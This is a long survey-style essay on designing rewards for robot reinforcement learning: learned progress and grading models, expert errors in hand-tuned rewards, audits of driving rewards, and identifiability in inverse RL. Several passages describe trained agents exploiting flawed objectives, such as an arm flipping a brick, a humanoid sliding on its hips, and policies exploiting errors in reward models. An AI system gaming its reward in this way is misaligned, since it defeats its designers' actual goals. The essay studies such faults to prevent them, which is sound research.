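Suppose a robot has to put two cans in a box. It puts in the first, then knocks it out. A model that judges only the outcome outputs "not done" throughout. A progress model should go from 0 to 0.5 and back to 0, and a relative model should give a negative score for knocking the can out. A temporal model might go from 20 seconds left to 10 and back to 20. A slower robot would have the same progress at each stage but more seconds left, so progress and time left are not interchangeable.

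Some methods from earlier sections fit this scheme. The value function in Physical Intelligence's RECAP is a temporal model, and Torne and colleagues' reward model is a relative one.

The right kind of output depends on its use. Someone choosing the best of ten recorded runs needs only a ranking. A robot in training needs a signal that responds to each step, and a progress score can provide this if it is used as the potential in Ng, Harada and Russell's formula. Without discounting, the robot with the cans would then earn 0.5 for putting the first can in and lose 0.5 for knocking it out.

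### Teaching a model what progress looks like

A progress model needs training videos labelled with progress, and labelling every frame by hand would take far too long. *ReWiND* (Zhang, Luo et al., 2025) instead computes each label from the frame's position in the video. In a successful demonstration with T frames, frame t gets the label t/T, so a ten-frame video of a robot picking up a cup has the labels 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. If the video is paired with an instruction for a different task, every frame gets 0.

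A model that has seen only successes may give high scores to failures too. Zhang and colleagues make artificial failures by playing part of a video backwards. For example, they might play the cup video forwards to frame 6, just after the robot grips the cup, and then rewind three frames. The labels rise to 0.6 and then fall to 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3. The edited video looks like a robot picking up the cup and then losing it, and training on it teaches the model to lower its score.

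The model could also predict the labels by counting frames, since later frames always have higher labels in an ordinary demonstration. To prevent this, the researchers mark the position of only the first frame. They train the model on about five demonstrations of each of 15 to 20 tasks in the robot's own surroundings, plus about 356,000 recordings from the public Open X-Embodiment collection. After that, a new variation on those tasks needs only a written description. Zhang and colleagues report that practice with these rewards made a real two-armed robot five times as successful as it was after initial training. A person still had to tell the robot when it had succeeded, because the range of scores differed too much between new tasks for a fixed threshold to work.

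In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) train a model to grade a whole run from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect completion). They chose grades after finding that simulated robots learned much faster from a model that graded progress than from one that judged only success or failure. A continuous score worked equally well, but people find five grades easier to apply consistently.

Most public robot recordings show successes, so Lee and colleagues had to create failures. They kept the video and changed the instruction. A recording of a robot putting a pepper in a pot gets a 5 for its original instruction, a middling grade for "place pepper in the shelf" and a 1 for "clean the pot". They also cut successful videos short, so the robot appears to stop partway. They then used a vision-language model to remove examples whose grades did not fit. Including real successes and failures that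 people had scored, they had 45,072 training examples.

Training on the artificial failures reduced the smaller RoboReward model's average grading error from 1.45 to 0.85. The larger model's average error was 0.67, the lowest of the 22 models tested. GPT-5 mini came close at 0.69 with no special training, and newer general-purpose models may well do better.

Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) point out in *Robometer* that elapsed time can't be used to label progress in a real failure. If a robot fumbles for a minute and drops the object, nobody can say how much progress it had made at second 30, but a successful run is still obviously better. Their model therefore learns from three signals: progress in successful runs, whether the task is finished, and which of two runs is better. The comparisons use failed runs, rewound videos and videos of the wrong task, and need no new human labels.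 The full dataset has more than a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot.

The test measured how well each model ranked failed, partly successful and successful runs in new settings, on a scale from −1 to 1. A version that learned only progress and completion scored 0.31. Adding comparisons raised the score to 0.54, and adding real failures raised it to 0.64.

Both groups then used their models to train real robot arms that already had a general-purpose policy. Each figure below comes from 20 test runs.

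| Task | Before training | RoboReward | Robometer | A person judging success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put a toy monkey on a towel | 5% | 50% | not tested | 75% |
| Open a drawer | 10% | 80% | not tested | 90% |
| One-stage task in the Robometer study | 20% | 55% | 85% | not tested |
| Two-stage task in the Robometer study | 20% | 20% | 70% | not tested |

In the first two tasks, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, Google's general model for robotics, got the robot to only 10 and 45 per cent. In the last two, RoboReward often gave the top score when the arm picked up the wrong object, which reinforced the mistake. The gains over the starting policies are too large to be luck, but the ranking of the two models is less certain, because each team ran its own comparison on just two tasks and the Robometer team used the smaller RoboReward model in its comparison.

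### One evaluator for many tasks

The main argument for reward models is that they scale to many tasks, since adding a task to a shared evaluator means writing a sentence instead of a new formula. The same model can also do other jobs. Robometer, for example, selected useful recordings from an unlabelled collection and detected failures in 100 runs of a real arm, where it did better on average than RoboReward.

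A shared evaluator also makes it practical to train where the robot will work. In the Robometer experiments, the model detected when an attempt had succeeded and triggered the move to the next stage, so a person only had to put the objects back. The one-stage task took at most 45 minutes of practice. HIL-SERL, by contrast, needs a new success detector for each task and an operator who watches throughout.

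Supporters of reward code reply that a large model is slow and hard to correct. Lee and colleagues trained each of RDA's tabletop policies for 50 million simulated steps. A reward model that scored those steps one at a time, at a tenth of a second each, would take 58 days per policy. A few lines of code add almost nothing to the training time. An engineer can also read the code and fix the line that is wrong, whereas correcting a reward model that overrates a clumsy grasp means collecting more data.

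These objections mostly concern simulation, while the case for reward models is mostly about real robots, where steps are few and precise measurements are scarce. An engineer could reasonably use code in simulation and a model on a real robot. RDA already uses both, with code computing the reward at each step and a model judging only a few runs of each finished policy.

### What people still write by hand

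Both methods still need a human designer. For reward code, somebody has to describe the task, build the simulator and write the prompts. RF-Agent's five kinds of revision, for example, are prompts that its designers wrote. Eureka and ERA-S also need a score to rank candidates. On three of BIRD's four benchmarks, ERA-S and most of the other methods used the benchmark's handcrafted reward as that score, so they still depended on the formula they were meant to replace.

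RDA and ERA-U avoid that formula, but a person still has to decide what to show the judge. BIRD's judge received 20 frames from each run. Some camera views hid the part of the scene that mattered, and the judge scored those clips anyway until people noticed and rendered them again. BIRD recommends giving the judge any quantity the task depends on, such as speed. Choosing those quantities is much like choosing the features in inverse reinforcement learning.

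Most of the manual work in reward models is in the labels. Lee and colleagues had to write a rule for when a run scores a 4 rather than a 3. Their rule gives a 4 to a run that misses "a single minor requirement", which leaves open what counts as minor. The Robometer team had to check ten recordings from each source to find out when the task ended, because operators often left the camera running after the task was done.

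Using elapsed time to measure progress also relies on assumptions that can be wrong. A robot that pauses for two seconds during a successful demonstration gets credit for two seconds of progress. Training on rewound demonstrations teaches a model that reversed movements are bad, but the survey by Liang and colleagues points out that real failures, such as dropping a cup, happen in forward time. The survey's tests found that step-by-step scores track the time elapsed in a run more closely than the state of the task. Robots trained against a fixed model can learn to exploit such errors. Unlike an error in a hand-written formula, which spoils one task, an error in these labels can affect every task the model judges.

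## Does testing catch the errors in hand-tuned rewards?

Engineers who tune rewards by hand rely on testing to find the errors in their first formula. If testing does find them, the main reason to replace handwritten formulas is the labour they take. But if tests miss many errors, a robot can pass every test and still fail when its surroundings or its training change.

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 expert practitioners and found that 92 per cent had designed their latest reward by trial and error. All eight teams that told Knox and colleagues how they arrived at their rewards for self-driving cars had also used trial and error.

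### Rewards that suit one learning algorithm

Booth and colleagues first checked whether a reward that works well in one learning set-up also works well in another. They used a version of Singh and colleagues' grid, where the learner cannot eat while thirsty. A reward function in this grid is four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. They tried 5,196 such functions, leaving out some that were plainly wrong. They trained ten learners on each function and counted the steps without hunger throughout training. Then they changed one setting, trained again and compared how the functions ranked in the two set-ups.

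A rank correlation of 1 means two rankings agree on every pair of rewards, and 0 means they disagree as often as they agree. When the researchers changed the discount factor, the correlations were between 0.04 and 0.12. When they changed the learning rate, which controls how far each new experience shifts the learner's estimates, the correlation was 0.11. A correlation of 0.12 means the two rankings agree on only about 56 per cent of pairs. With one reward, learners averaged about 94,000 of 400,000 training steps without hunger at a discount factor of 0.8, but only about 13,000 at 0.99.

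Changing the algorithm had a similar effect. The researchers tested 107 expert-written rewards with four algorithms, including PPO, a common choice for walking robots. Among the six pairs of algorithms, the highest correlation was 0.25, and the other five were between −0.08 and 0.13. One reward led to 232,055 steps without hunger under one algorithm and 107 steps under another. The researchers had chosen this example because the gap was so large. In 30 further runs, the gap narrowed to roughly 139,000 steps against 15,000, still a factor of nine.

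These numbers do not show that the rewards were wrong. The count covers all of training, so a correct reward ranks low if the learner is slow to learn from it. A reward that suits only one algorithm and its settings is also not a problem for a team that never changes them, but few teams keep both fixed. Knox and colleagues suspect that designers usually train for longer on the final reward than they did on the versions they tested. That change alone would put the reward in a setting where nobody has tested it.

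### What 30 experts wrote

Booth and colleagues then gave 30 people an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings for the same kind of grid. Most were doctoral students, and all had studied reinforcement learning in depth or used it in research. The ten best entries earned a bonus. Food and water moved to new corners each time a participant trained a new learner, and the reward had to work in all 12 possible layouts.

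Because the grid is small, the researchers could calculate the best policy for each submitted reward and check whether an agent following it ate as often as one following the best policy for the task itself. With food and water in neighbouring corners, 83 per cent of the rewards passed. With food and water in opposite corners, only 47 per cent passed, and the other 53 per cent of the experts had written a misspecified reward.

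The participants tested their rewards, but on too few layouts. Only four of the 12 layouts put food and water in opposite corners, and the other eight are easier. If all 12 are equally likely, an expert who trained one learner on a finished reward had a two-in-three chance of getting an easier layout.

The study also found that 68 per cent of experts overfitted their reward, meaning it suited their own choice of algorithm or settings at the expense of others. This figure is weaker evidence. It covers only the 22 people who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easier layouts. They counted as overfitting if any reward they had rejected gave at least 20,000 more steps without hunger than their final choice, over a million steps of training, with any of three standard algorithms, even one they had not used. Some cases far exceeded that threshold, though. One participant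 rejected a reward that scored 138,092 with one of the algorithms and submitted another that scored 1,031.

### Scoring moments instead of sums

Recordings of what the experts said as they worked show that 83 per cent of them set the four numbers by asking how good each situation was. One participant gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and −1 for being both. The best policy under these rewards is to stand at the water and drink forever, although the numbers seem to rank the four situations sensibly.

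Adding up the rewards shows why. Suppose the food is nine steps from the water. The learner walks there hungry (9 × 0.3 = 2.7), eats for ten steps until it gets thirsty (10 × 1 = 10), and walks back hungry and thirsty (9 × −1 = −9). The trip earns 3.7 in 28 steps, while staying at the water for 28 steps earns 8.4 (28 × 0.3). In practice, the trip earns even less, because the learner often gets thirsty on the way.

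If the food is only three steps away, the same kind of trip earns 7.9 in 16 steps, while staying put earns 4.8. A designer who happened to test that layout would see the learner eat. Booth and colleagues found this pattern in another participant's reward, which worked when food and water were in neighbouring corners but failed when they were in opposite ones.

Nearly all the experts (97 per cent) added shaping, although every available algorithm could learn the task from a reward for eating alone. Only 30 per cent mentioned how rewards accumulate. Engineers account for accumulation when they clip a walking robot's reward at zero, because a robot that keeps receiving negative rewards can get a higher total by falling early.

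The study covers one toy task, and an hour is far less time than a robotics team would spend. A walking reward also has perhaps 20 terms, compared with four numbers in the study's reward, and nobody can calculate the best policy for a humanoid to check the result against.

### An audit of driving rewards

Knox and colleagues tested published rewards without training anything. They estimated the return each reward would give to a few simple drives, then compared the resulting ranking with the one any sensible passenger would choose. They fully reconstructed the rewards from ten of the 19 papers they examined, largely by writing to the researchers, and could do the calculation for nine. One of the shaped rewards penalized lane changes, which would discourage a car from moving away from an erratic driver.

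Seven of the nine rewards gave a higher return to a car that drives well until it crashes halfway than to a car that stays parked, although one of the seven was for a racing video game, where real safety standards do not apply. The reward published with the driving simulator CARLA, for instance, gives 1 point per metre of progress and deducts at most 0.00002 for damage. The auditors estimate that a parked car gets 0, a car that crashes halfway along a 1-kilometre route gets 501, and a car that arrives gets 1,003.

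For the two remaining rewards, the auditors calculated how many crashes the reward would tolerate before parking became the better choice. At this indifference point, driving and parking have the same expected return:

return of parking = p × return of a successful drive + (1 − p) × return of a crash

Knox and colleagues give an example in which a crash has a return of −10, parking −5 and a successful drive 10. If p is the share of drives that succeed, driving and parking have the same average return when 10p − 10(1 − p) = −5, so p is 0.25, or one success for every three crashes. If the route is 1 kilometre long and crashes happen halfway, the car covers 1/3 + 1/2 = 0.83 kilometres per collision. A car that crashes less often than that gets a higher average return by driving than by staying parked.

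One of the two real rewards was for crossing intersections. Its returns were −10.1 for a crash, −1 for waiting and 0.8 for success, so crossing has a higher expected return than waiting when the chance of success, p, is above 0.83. On a route of about 20 metres, that allows one collision every 110 metres. The other reward, the strictest of the nine, allowed one every 1.02 kilometres. The auditors estimate that drunk drivers aged 16 and 17 in the United States crash about 2,000 times less often than the strictest reward allows.

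A car trained on one of these rewards would not necessarily crash often. Under the CARLA reward, a crash halfway through the route loses the 500 points still to come, so the best policy avoids crashing there. The flaw appears when few points remain or when crashes are hard to avoid. A collision in the last metre lowers the return only from 1,003 to about 1,000, and the car would set out in a snowstorm when a careful driver would stay at home.

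Designers have kept collision penalties low because an untrained car crashes constantly, and under a realistic penalty it may learn that the safest choice is never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to a realistic level as the car improves, much as designers of walking robots phase in their penalties.

### Faults in robots and in their tests

Some faults are obvious once a person looks at what the robot does. Popov and colleagues (2017) rewarded a robot arm for the height of a brick's underside, as a sign that it had lifted the brick, but the arm flipped the brick over.

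A recent humanoid had a fault that its statistics did not reveal. In *Beyond Reward Hacking*, Bora (2026) trained a simulated robot 1.91 metres tall to walk on rough ground. He had removed the penalty on turning the waist because the settings came from a different robot that turns at the hips. With no term for the waist in the reward, minor side effects of the other terms pushed it in one direction until it reached its limit, and the robot walked with its waist twisted by 45 degrees at every step. It fell in 2.8 per cent of runs, compared with 5.3 per cent for the corrected policy, and earned more reward, so an engineer who chose between them by these numbers, as many do, would have kept the faulty policy.

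The same robot crept forward whenever it was told to stand still, because the bell-shaped tracking term is so flat near its peak that a robot drifting at 0.2 metres per second still gets 85 per cent of the full reward. Bora added a penalty proportional to the drift, and the robot slowed to between 0.01 and 0.04 metres per second.

His tests also had faults. To measure balance, he started many simulated robots together and pushed them all after the same delay. A push of 0.5 metres per second from one side knocked over 88 per cent of them, but a push of 2.0 from the same side knocked over only 50 per cent. The robots were walking in step, so each push reached all of them at the same point in their stride, and adding more robots would only have made the wrong figure more precise. When he pushed each robot at a random time within a second, stronger pushes knocked over more of them, from 3 per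 cent at 0.5 metres per second to 47 per cent at 2.0.

Another test averaged the error over ten joints and a whole movement. The robot was supposed to lift one leg, and training moved on to a larger lift whenever the average error was below 0.25 radians. The average stayed around 0.07 radians while the hip that should have lifted the leg missed its target by about 1 radian (59 degrees). The robot passed every check without ever lifting its foot. Bora recommends testing the largest error instead of the average, and treating a test as unproven until it has failed a robot. His evidence comes from one simulated robot and one series of training runs, but these mistakes are easy to make in any laboratory that tests robots in batches.

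The rule that ends a run when the torso sinks too low can also hide a fault. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Batra and colleagues removed this rule from a standard humanoid task and searched for as many different gaits as possible. The humanoid dropped to the ground and slid on its hips, its feet rarely touching the floor. No test that kept the rule could have revealed this gait. Engineers who phase the rule out, as Bohlinger and Peters do, depend on the rest of the reward to prevent such gaits.

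Dharna and colleagues conclude from 26 such stories, drawn from many areas of machine learning, that new objectives "should remain untrusted even after extensive experimentation". But the stories cannot be used to estimate how often tests fail, because the collectors chose them for being surprising and each describes a fault that somebody noticed.

### What tuning does catch

The best evidence that testing catches errors comes from Knox and colleagues, who audited the driving rewards. They saw no blatantly catastrophic loophole in the behaviour of the trained cars, and they suggest this is because designers work by trial and error and would change the reward if they spotted one. The one exploited flaw they describe is mild. A racing car kept to the centre of the track, even where another line would have been faster, because it was rewarded for staying there. The rewards also came from research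 papers, and a company would presumably check a car more strictly before selling it.

Physical trials catch errors that simulators can't. A gait that depends on joints vibrating at a frequency real hardware can't reach will fail on a real robot. The Eureka policy failed in a physical trial when it left a Unitree Go1 standing still. People watching video also notice things that scores don't measure, as the two raters in the BIRD study did.

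But a physical trial can miss errors if its measurements are inadequate. Dharna and colleagues describe a 2002 experiment in which a search algorithm configured real electronic circuits to produce a steady signal. One circuit got a nearly perfect score, but an oscilloscope then showed that its output was not steady, because the circuit was picking up radio waves from nearby computers. The automatic scoring had sampled the signal for only two milliseconds, which was too short to show that it was unsteady.

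Testing catches gross faults in situations that engineers have tried and observed. It is much less reliable for rare layouts, later changes to the training, and quantities that nobody measures, such as the force of a robot's hand on a patient. Many heuristic terms in a walking reward concern the robot's gait, which anyone can see, so tuning probably works better for walking robots than it would for care robots.

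### Comparing a reward's ranking with a person's

Designers can catch some errors before training. Knox and colleagues suggest taking a run with a visible fault, editing out the fault and calculating the return for each version. If the faulty run scores higher, the reward probably encourages the fault.

Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turn such comparisons into a score, the trajectory alignment coefficient. A person ranks a set of runs, a computer ranks the same runs by their return, and the coefficient measures how far the two rankings agree:

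coefficient = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, and Q is the number they put in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only in the reward's ranking, and Y is the number tied only in the person's ranking. The result is 1 for complete agreement and −1 for complete disagreement.

In one driving example, a successful trip has a return of 10, parking 0 and a crash −50. A car that succeeds 90 per cent of the time and otherwise crashes has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so the reward ranks it above parking, although most people would rather stay parked. These four options form six pairs. The reward matches people's preferences on five pairs and not on the sixth, so the coefficient is (5 − 1) / 6 = 0.67. Potential-based shaping leaves the coefficient unchanged if the runs being compared start from the same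 situations.

The researchers tested the coefficient on 11 practitioners, who had to choose the better of two rewards for the hunger and thirst grid. When they saw only the formulas and a ranked set of 12 runs, they picked the reward that trained better policies 65 per cent of the time. The figure was 93 per cent when they also saw the coefficient, and 95 per cent with an added chart of the disagreements. But the ranking came from the task measure itself instead of a human expert, so it contained no mistakes, and the practitioners did not have to spend time producing it.

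The 2026 study by Muslimani and colleagues used the same coefficient as its agreement score, which helped practitioners tune rewards for landing a spacecraft. The group without the coefficient had only five people, and the wide spread of their results is consistent with one person's reward working every time and the other four people's rewards never working. Even with the coefficient, participants changed their weights 44 times on average.

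Neither study compares the coefficient with the usual way of testing, because no participant trained a policy while choosing or tuning a reward. The researchers ruled out training as too slow for a study with people. The coefficient also covers only runs that somebody has ranked. If none of them shows a humanoid sliding on its hips, a reward function that gives high reward for sliding can still score 1. Muslimani and colleagues recommend including runs from policies partly trained on different rewards, so that the set contains varied behaviour. An engineer could also add runs from each newly trained policy, which would make the coefficient part of the tuning loop instead of a substitute for it.

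### A test that could settle the dispute

A decisive experiment would count the errors that remain after engineers are satisfied with a reward. It could run as follows:

1. Thirty robotics engineers each tune a walking reward with their usual methods until they would approve the robot for use.
2. Researchers freeze the rewards and train new policies under four conditions: as before, for ten times as long, with a different algorithm, and on terrain that the engineers never saw.
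3. The engineers and a panel of outsiders watch unlabelled clips, alongside readings of force and joint position, and mark every policy they would reject.
4. The policies that pass go onto a physical robot, and the same people judge them again.

The "as before" condition is necessary because training is partly random, and some policies would fail even if nothing had changed. Researchers could also plant known faults in working rewards, for instance by deleting the term for the waist, and count how many the engineers find. This would give a detection rate, which can't be calculated from case reports. Another group could tune with the alignment coefficient, to test whether it helps engineers find errors they would miss by watching the robot.

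The computing would be manageable. With five training runs per reward and condition, at 20 minutes for an ordinary run, the first 30 rewards would take about 650 hours, or 27 days, on one graphics processor. It would be harder to find 30 engineers willing to tune a reward properly. If the panel rejected only a few more policies under the changed conditions than under the original one, engineers would have good reason to trust their tests. If it rejected about half, as the 53 per cent on the small grid might suggest, approval after tuning would be little evidence that a policy was acceptable outside the conditions the engineers had tested.

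## Can demonstrations and comparisons determine a reward?

Inferring a reward from people's behaviour or judgements avoids the errors of a handwritten formula only if the data rule out wrong rewards. A reward is *identifiable* if unlimited data of a given kind would single it out, or leave only rewards whose differences are harmless. If the expert is assumed to always act optimally, a reward of zero everywhere fits any recording, because it makes every action optimal. A model that allows for occasional mistakes, such as maximum-entropy inference, excludes the zero reward, because an expert with that reward would act at random. But it can't distinguish between rewards that differ only by a potential-based bonus. Whether such differences are harmless depends on what changes after training.

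### Two rewards that agree until the robot changes

Suppose a small robot on a track can be in two places, at a charger or at the far end. The command "forwards" takes it to the charger or keeps it there, and "backwards" takes it to the far end or keeps it there. An expert nearly always chooses forwards. Two rewards fit this behaviour equally well:

- the charger reward, which gives 1 for every step that starts at the charger and 0 for every other step
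- the motor reward, which gives 0 for forwards and −0.9 for backwards

With a discount factor of 0.9, a robot that stays at the charger has a return of 10 under the charger reward, and one that starts at the far end can get 0.9 × 10 = 9. One backwards command at the charger, followed by perfect behaviour, gives a return of 1 + 0.9 × 9 = 9.1, so the mistake lowers the return by 0.9. A backwards command at the far end lowers it by the same amount, as does every backwards command under the motor reward. The predicted behaviour is therefore the same under both rewards, including how often an imperfect expert makes a mistake.

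Suppose somebody rewires the motor so that "forwards" moves the robot away from the charger. A robot trained on the charger reward learns to use "backwards" and reaches the charger, while a robot trained on the motor reward keeps choosing "forwards" and ends up at the far end with an empty battery. A moving floor that reversed the effect of both commands would distinguish the two rewards in the same way.

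### What a second environment adds

In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) calculated how much of the reward an expert's behaviour leaves undetermined. They assume that the expert chooses better actions more often but gives every action some chance, and that an observer knows these exact probabilities, the discount factor and the effects of each action. The observer can then assign any expected return to each state, and exactly one reward will fit both those returns and the behaviour, so one number per state remains free. On a grid of 100 squares with four possible moves, the reward consists of 400 numbers, and the behaviour reduces the unknowns from 400 to 100. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends this kind of result from finite lists of states and actions to more general spaces, such as the continuous joint angles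 of a robot.

Cao and colleagues also proved that a second expert with the same reward can remove the ambiguity, apart from an added constant, if the second expert has a different discount factor or works where actions have different effects. The two settings must differ enough that the following equation holds for every state and action only if w or v is constant:

w(s) − γ₁ × average₁ of w(s′) = v(s) − γ₂ × average₂ of v(s′)

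Here w and v are potentials for the two settings, and each average is over the states the action can lead to in that setting. If two varying potentials satisfied the equation, they would change the reward in the same way in both settings, and neither expert's behaviour would reveal the change.

The original and rewired robots meet this condition, as do two experts on the original robot with discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5. For the more short-sighted expert, a backwards command loses 0.5 under the charger reward but still 0.9 under the motor reward. With a standard noise level, that expert would choose backwards 38 per cent of the time under the charger reward and 29 per cent under the motor reward. If the second discount factor were 0.89, the figures would be 29.1 and 28.9 per cent, and telling them apart would take hundreds of thousands of observed commands. Cao and colleagues warn that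 estimation errors matter a great deal when two settings are this similar.

Varied environments are probably the best answer to the ambiguity, because simulators make it easy to change a robot's limbs or the friction of its floor. However, an expert has to demonstrate the task in each version and want the same thing every time. A designer who only needs a reward that transfers may not have to identify it fully. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a 2022 proof that sufficiently different environments can guarantee transfer without full identification.

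Another approach is to require that the reward depend only on the state. This rules out the motor reward, and the track data then determine the reward up to an added constant. Cao and colleagues give an exact condition for when this works, clarifying the one that Fu and colleagues used for their simulated ant. But most walking rewards penalise sudden changes in the motor commands, which a reward that depends only on the state generally can't do.

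*Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) considers other assumptions, including sparsity, which here means that most entries in the reward are zero. Sparsity would not determine the reward in the track example, because the charger reward and the motor reward each have two zeros among their four entries, and no other reward that fits the behaviour has more.

### What each kind of data leaves open

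*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2022) identifies what several kinds of data cannot determine about a reward, assuming unlimited data and a correct model of the person.

| Data | What remains open | Enough to find the best policy in the same environment? |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations by a perfect expert | Any change that keeps the same actions best | Yes |
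| Demonstrations with random errors | Potential-based bonuses, and how an action's average reward is split among its possible outcomes | Yes |
| Comparisons of clips of any length, with random errors | Rewards for events that can't happen | Yes |
| Comparisons of clips without errors | At least the scale of the reward, and sometimes much more | Not always |

Supporters of reward learning can therefore reply that they seldom need the true reward. As long as the robot and its surroundings stay the same, the charger reward and the motor reward lead to equally good policies. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) similarly seeks only a reward that approximately preserves how several agents respond to one another. Even this can be impossible if the data come from a single fixed pair of policies.

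Error-free comparisons contain less information about a reward than comparisons with mistakes. Suppose a robot can jump a gap, with equal chances of gaining 11 and losing 10, or stay where it is for 0. Jumping is worth 0.5 on average, so the robot should jump. If a successful jump gained only 9, jumping would be worth −0.5 and the robot should stay. A person who never errs gives the same answers in both cases, preferring a successful jump to staying and staying to a failed jump. If the person makes random errors, the size of the gain affects how often they err. At one noise level, they would choose the successful jump over staying 75 per cent of the time if it gained 11 and 71 per cent if it gained 9. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that this inference depends on errors having exactly the assumed form.

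The claim that the true reward is unnecessary is weakest when a robot moves from simulation to the real world. Suppose each step in simulation has a 10 per cent chance of slipping. One candidate reward gives 1 for a firm step and −9 for a slip, and another gives 0 for both. Both average 0 per step, so demonstrations can't distinguish them. On a real floor where half the steps slip, the first averages −4 and the second still averages 0. Skalse and colleagues proved that if enough actions have different outcome probabilities in the new environment, demonstrations place essentially no limit on the learned reward there. This worst-case result applies to rewards that can depend on an action's outcome.

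Combining several kinds of feedback helps identify a reward only when each kind leaves different aspects of the reward undetermined. Skalse and colleagues found that most kinds of data leave similar aspects undetermined in a single environment, so data from a new environment may help more than a new kind of feedback.

### What people want and how they err

All of these results assume a known link between people's rewards and their behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They describe a person as a reward and a planner, which is the process that turns the reward into actions, including any biases. For any behaviour and any reward, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward. If an expert usually takes path B, they may prefer B, or they may prefer path A and have a bad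 habit. Watching them in more places doesn't necessarily show which is true.

Preferring the simplest explanation does not solve the problem either. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair, and some of the simplest pairs are absurd:

- The person wants nothing and follows a fixed rule.
- The person gets a reward for doing whatever they do, and maximises it at every step.
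- The person gets a penalty for doing whatever they do, and seeks out that penalty at every step.

These programs need little more than a description of the behaviour. A sensible account also has to describe the person's biases in detail, so it is probably longer, though Armstrong and Mindermann argue this only informally. Reversing the sign of the reward and having the planner minimise it instead of maximising it also produces an account of about the same length, in which the person wants the opposite.

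They propose adding "normative assumptions" about which rewards are likely and what counts as a mistake. For most robot tasks, some of these assumptions are easy to accept. A person who steers an arm to put a mug on a plate almost certainly wants the mug on the plate. It is harder to know whether the person moves the arm slowly to be careful or because the controls are unfamiliar.

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask how wrong an assumed model of human behavior can be before the inferred reward becomes unreliable. They count two rewards as equivalent if they have the same best policies or, more strictly, if they rank all policies in the same order. A wrong model is safe only if the person behaves exactly as the model predicts someone with an equivalent reward would.

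A model can pass this test even if it misjudges a person's consistency, because that error changes only the scale of the inferred reward and not which policies are best. But it can fail if it misjudges their patience. Suppose a demonstrator with a discount factor of 0.8 per step fetches a parcel worth 1 that is two steps away instead of a parcel worth 3 that is ten steps away. After discounting, the near parcel is worth 0.64 to them and the far one 0.32. A model that assumes a discount factor of 0.99 would infer that the near parcel is worth at least 0.92 times as much as the far one before discounting. A patient robot trained on this reward would fetch the near parcel, even though the far one is worth three times as much.

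### Summed reward and regret

Learning from comparisons also requires a model of people. With the Bradley–Terry model, researchers usually assume that people judge a clip by the sum of its rewards. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people judge it by regret, which measures how far the decisions in the clip fall short of the best ones. When actions have predictable results:

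regret = best return from the first state − (rewards in the clip + best return from the last state)

Suppose a delivery van gets a reward of −1 per step and is ten steps from its goal. A clip of it driving two steps towards the goal has a regret of −10 − (−2 − 8) = 0. A clip of it driving two steps away has a regret of −10 − (−2 − 12) = 4. The rewards in each clip add up to −2, so the summed-reward model predicts that people will choose the two clips equally often. The regret model predicts that they will choose the first clip 98 per cent of the time.

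To compare the models, Knox and colleagues recruited people online and taught them a delivery game on a grid of 100 squares. Reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep cost $50, and each step cost a small amount that depended on the road. Participants practised driving the van and then judged 40 to 50 pairs of clips. After removing people who did poorly on a comprehension test or preferred hitting a sheep, they had 1,812 answers from 50 people.

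The regret model predicted the answers better, with an average loss of 0.57, compared with 0.62 for the summed-reward model and 0.69 for guessing. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 57, 54 and 50 per cent for the answer the person gave, so neither model predicted individual choices well. With rewards learned from about 18 to 90 answers, the regret model produced near-optimal driving more often than the summed-reward model, and with about 180 answers or more, both always produced it. The participants had learned the reward beforehand, and the game is far simpler than most robot tasks. The regret model also fits only if people can recognise good decisions, which is harder in an unfamiliar task.

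Under the summed-reward model, comparisons of equally long clips don't show whether a constant has been added to every step's reward. Such a constant matters when runs can end early. If it is 2, the van gains 1 per step instead of losing 1, so its best policy is never to arrive. Skalse and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by allowing comparisons between clips of different lengths. Under the regret model, the added constant changes the predicted answers, and Knox and colleagues proved that unlimited comparisons then determine which policies are best.

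Their proof covers only the environment where people made the comparisons. On the track, a backwards command has a regret of 0.9 under both the charger reward and the motor reward, so people who judge by regret would give the same answers under either. People who judge by summed reward would prefer a step at the charger to a step at the far end under the charger reward, but not under the motor reward. If people judge by regret, their comparisons contain less information about a changed robot than the summed-reward model implies.

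*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens when people judge by regret but the algorithm assumes they add up rewards. The algorithm then learns the negative regret of each step as if it were the reward. On the track, this would produce the motor reward.

### Cues that worked only in the training data

Even a correct model of how people answer is not enough to determine the reward if several features of a clip predict their answers. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained reward networks for three simulated robot arms, using 52,326 comparisons for each. A script answered the comparisons using the true reward. The team then trained some policies on the learned rewards and others on the true rewards.

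| Task | Accuracy on new comparisons | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

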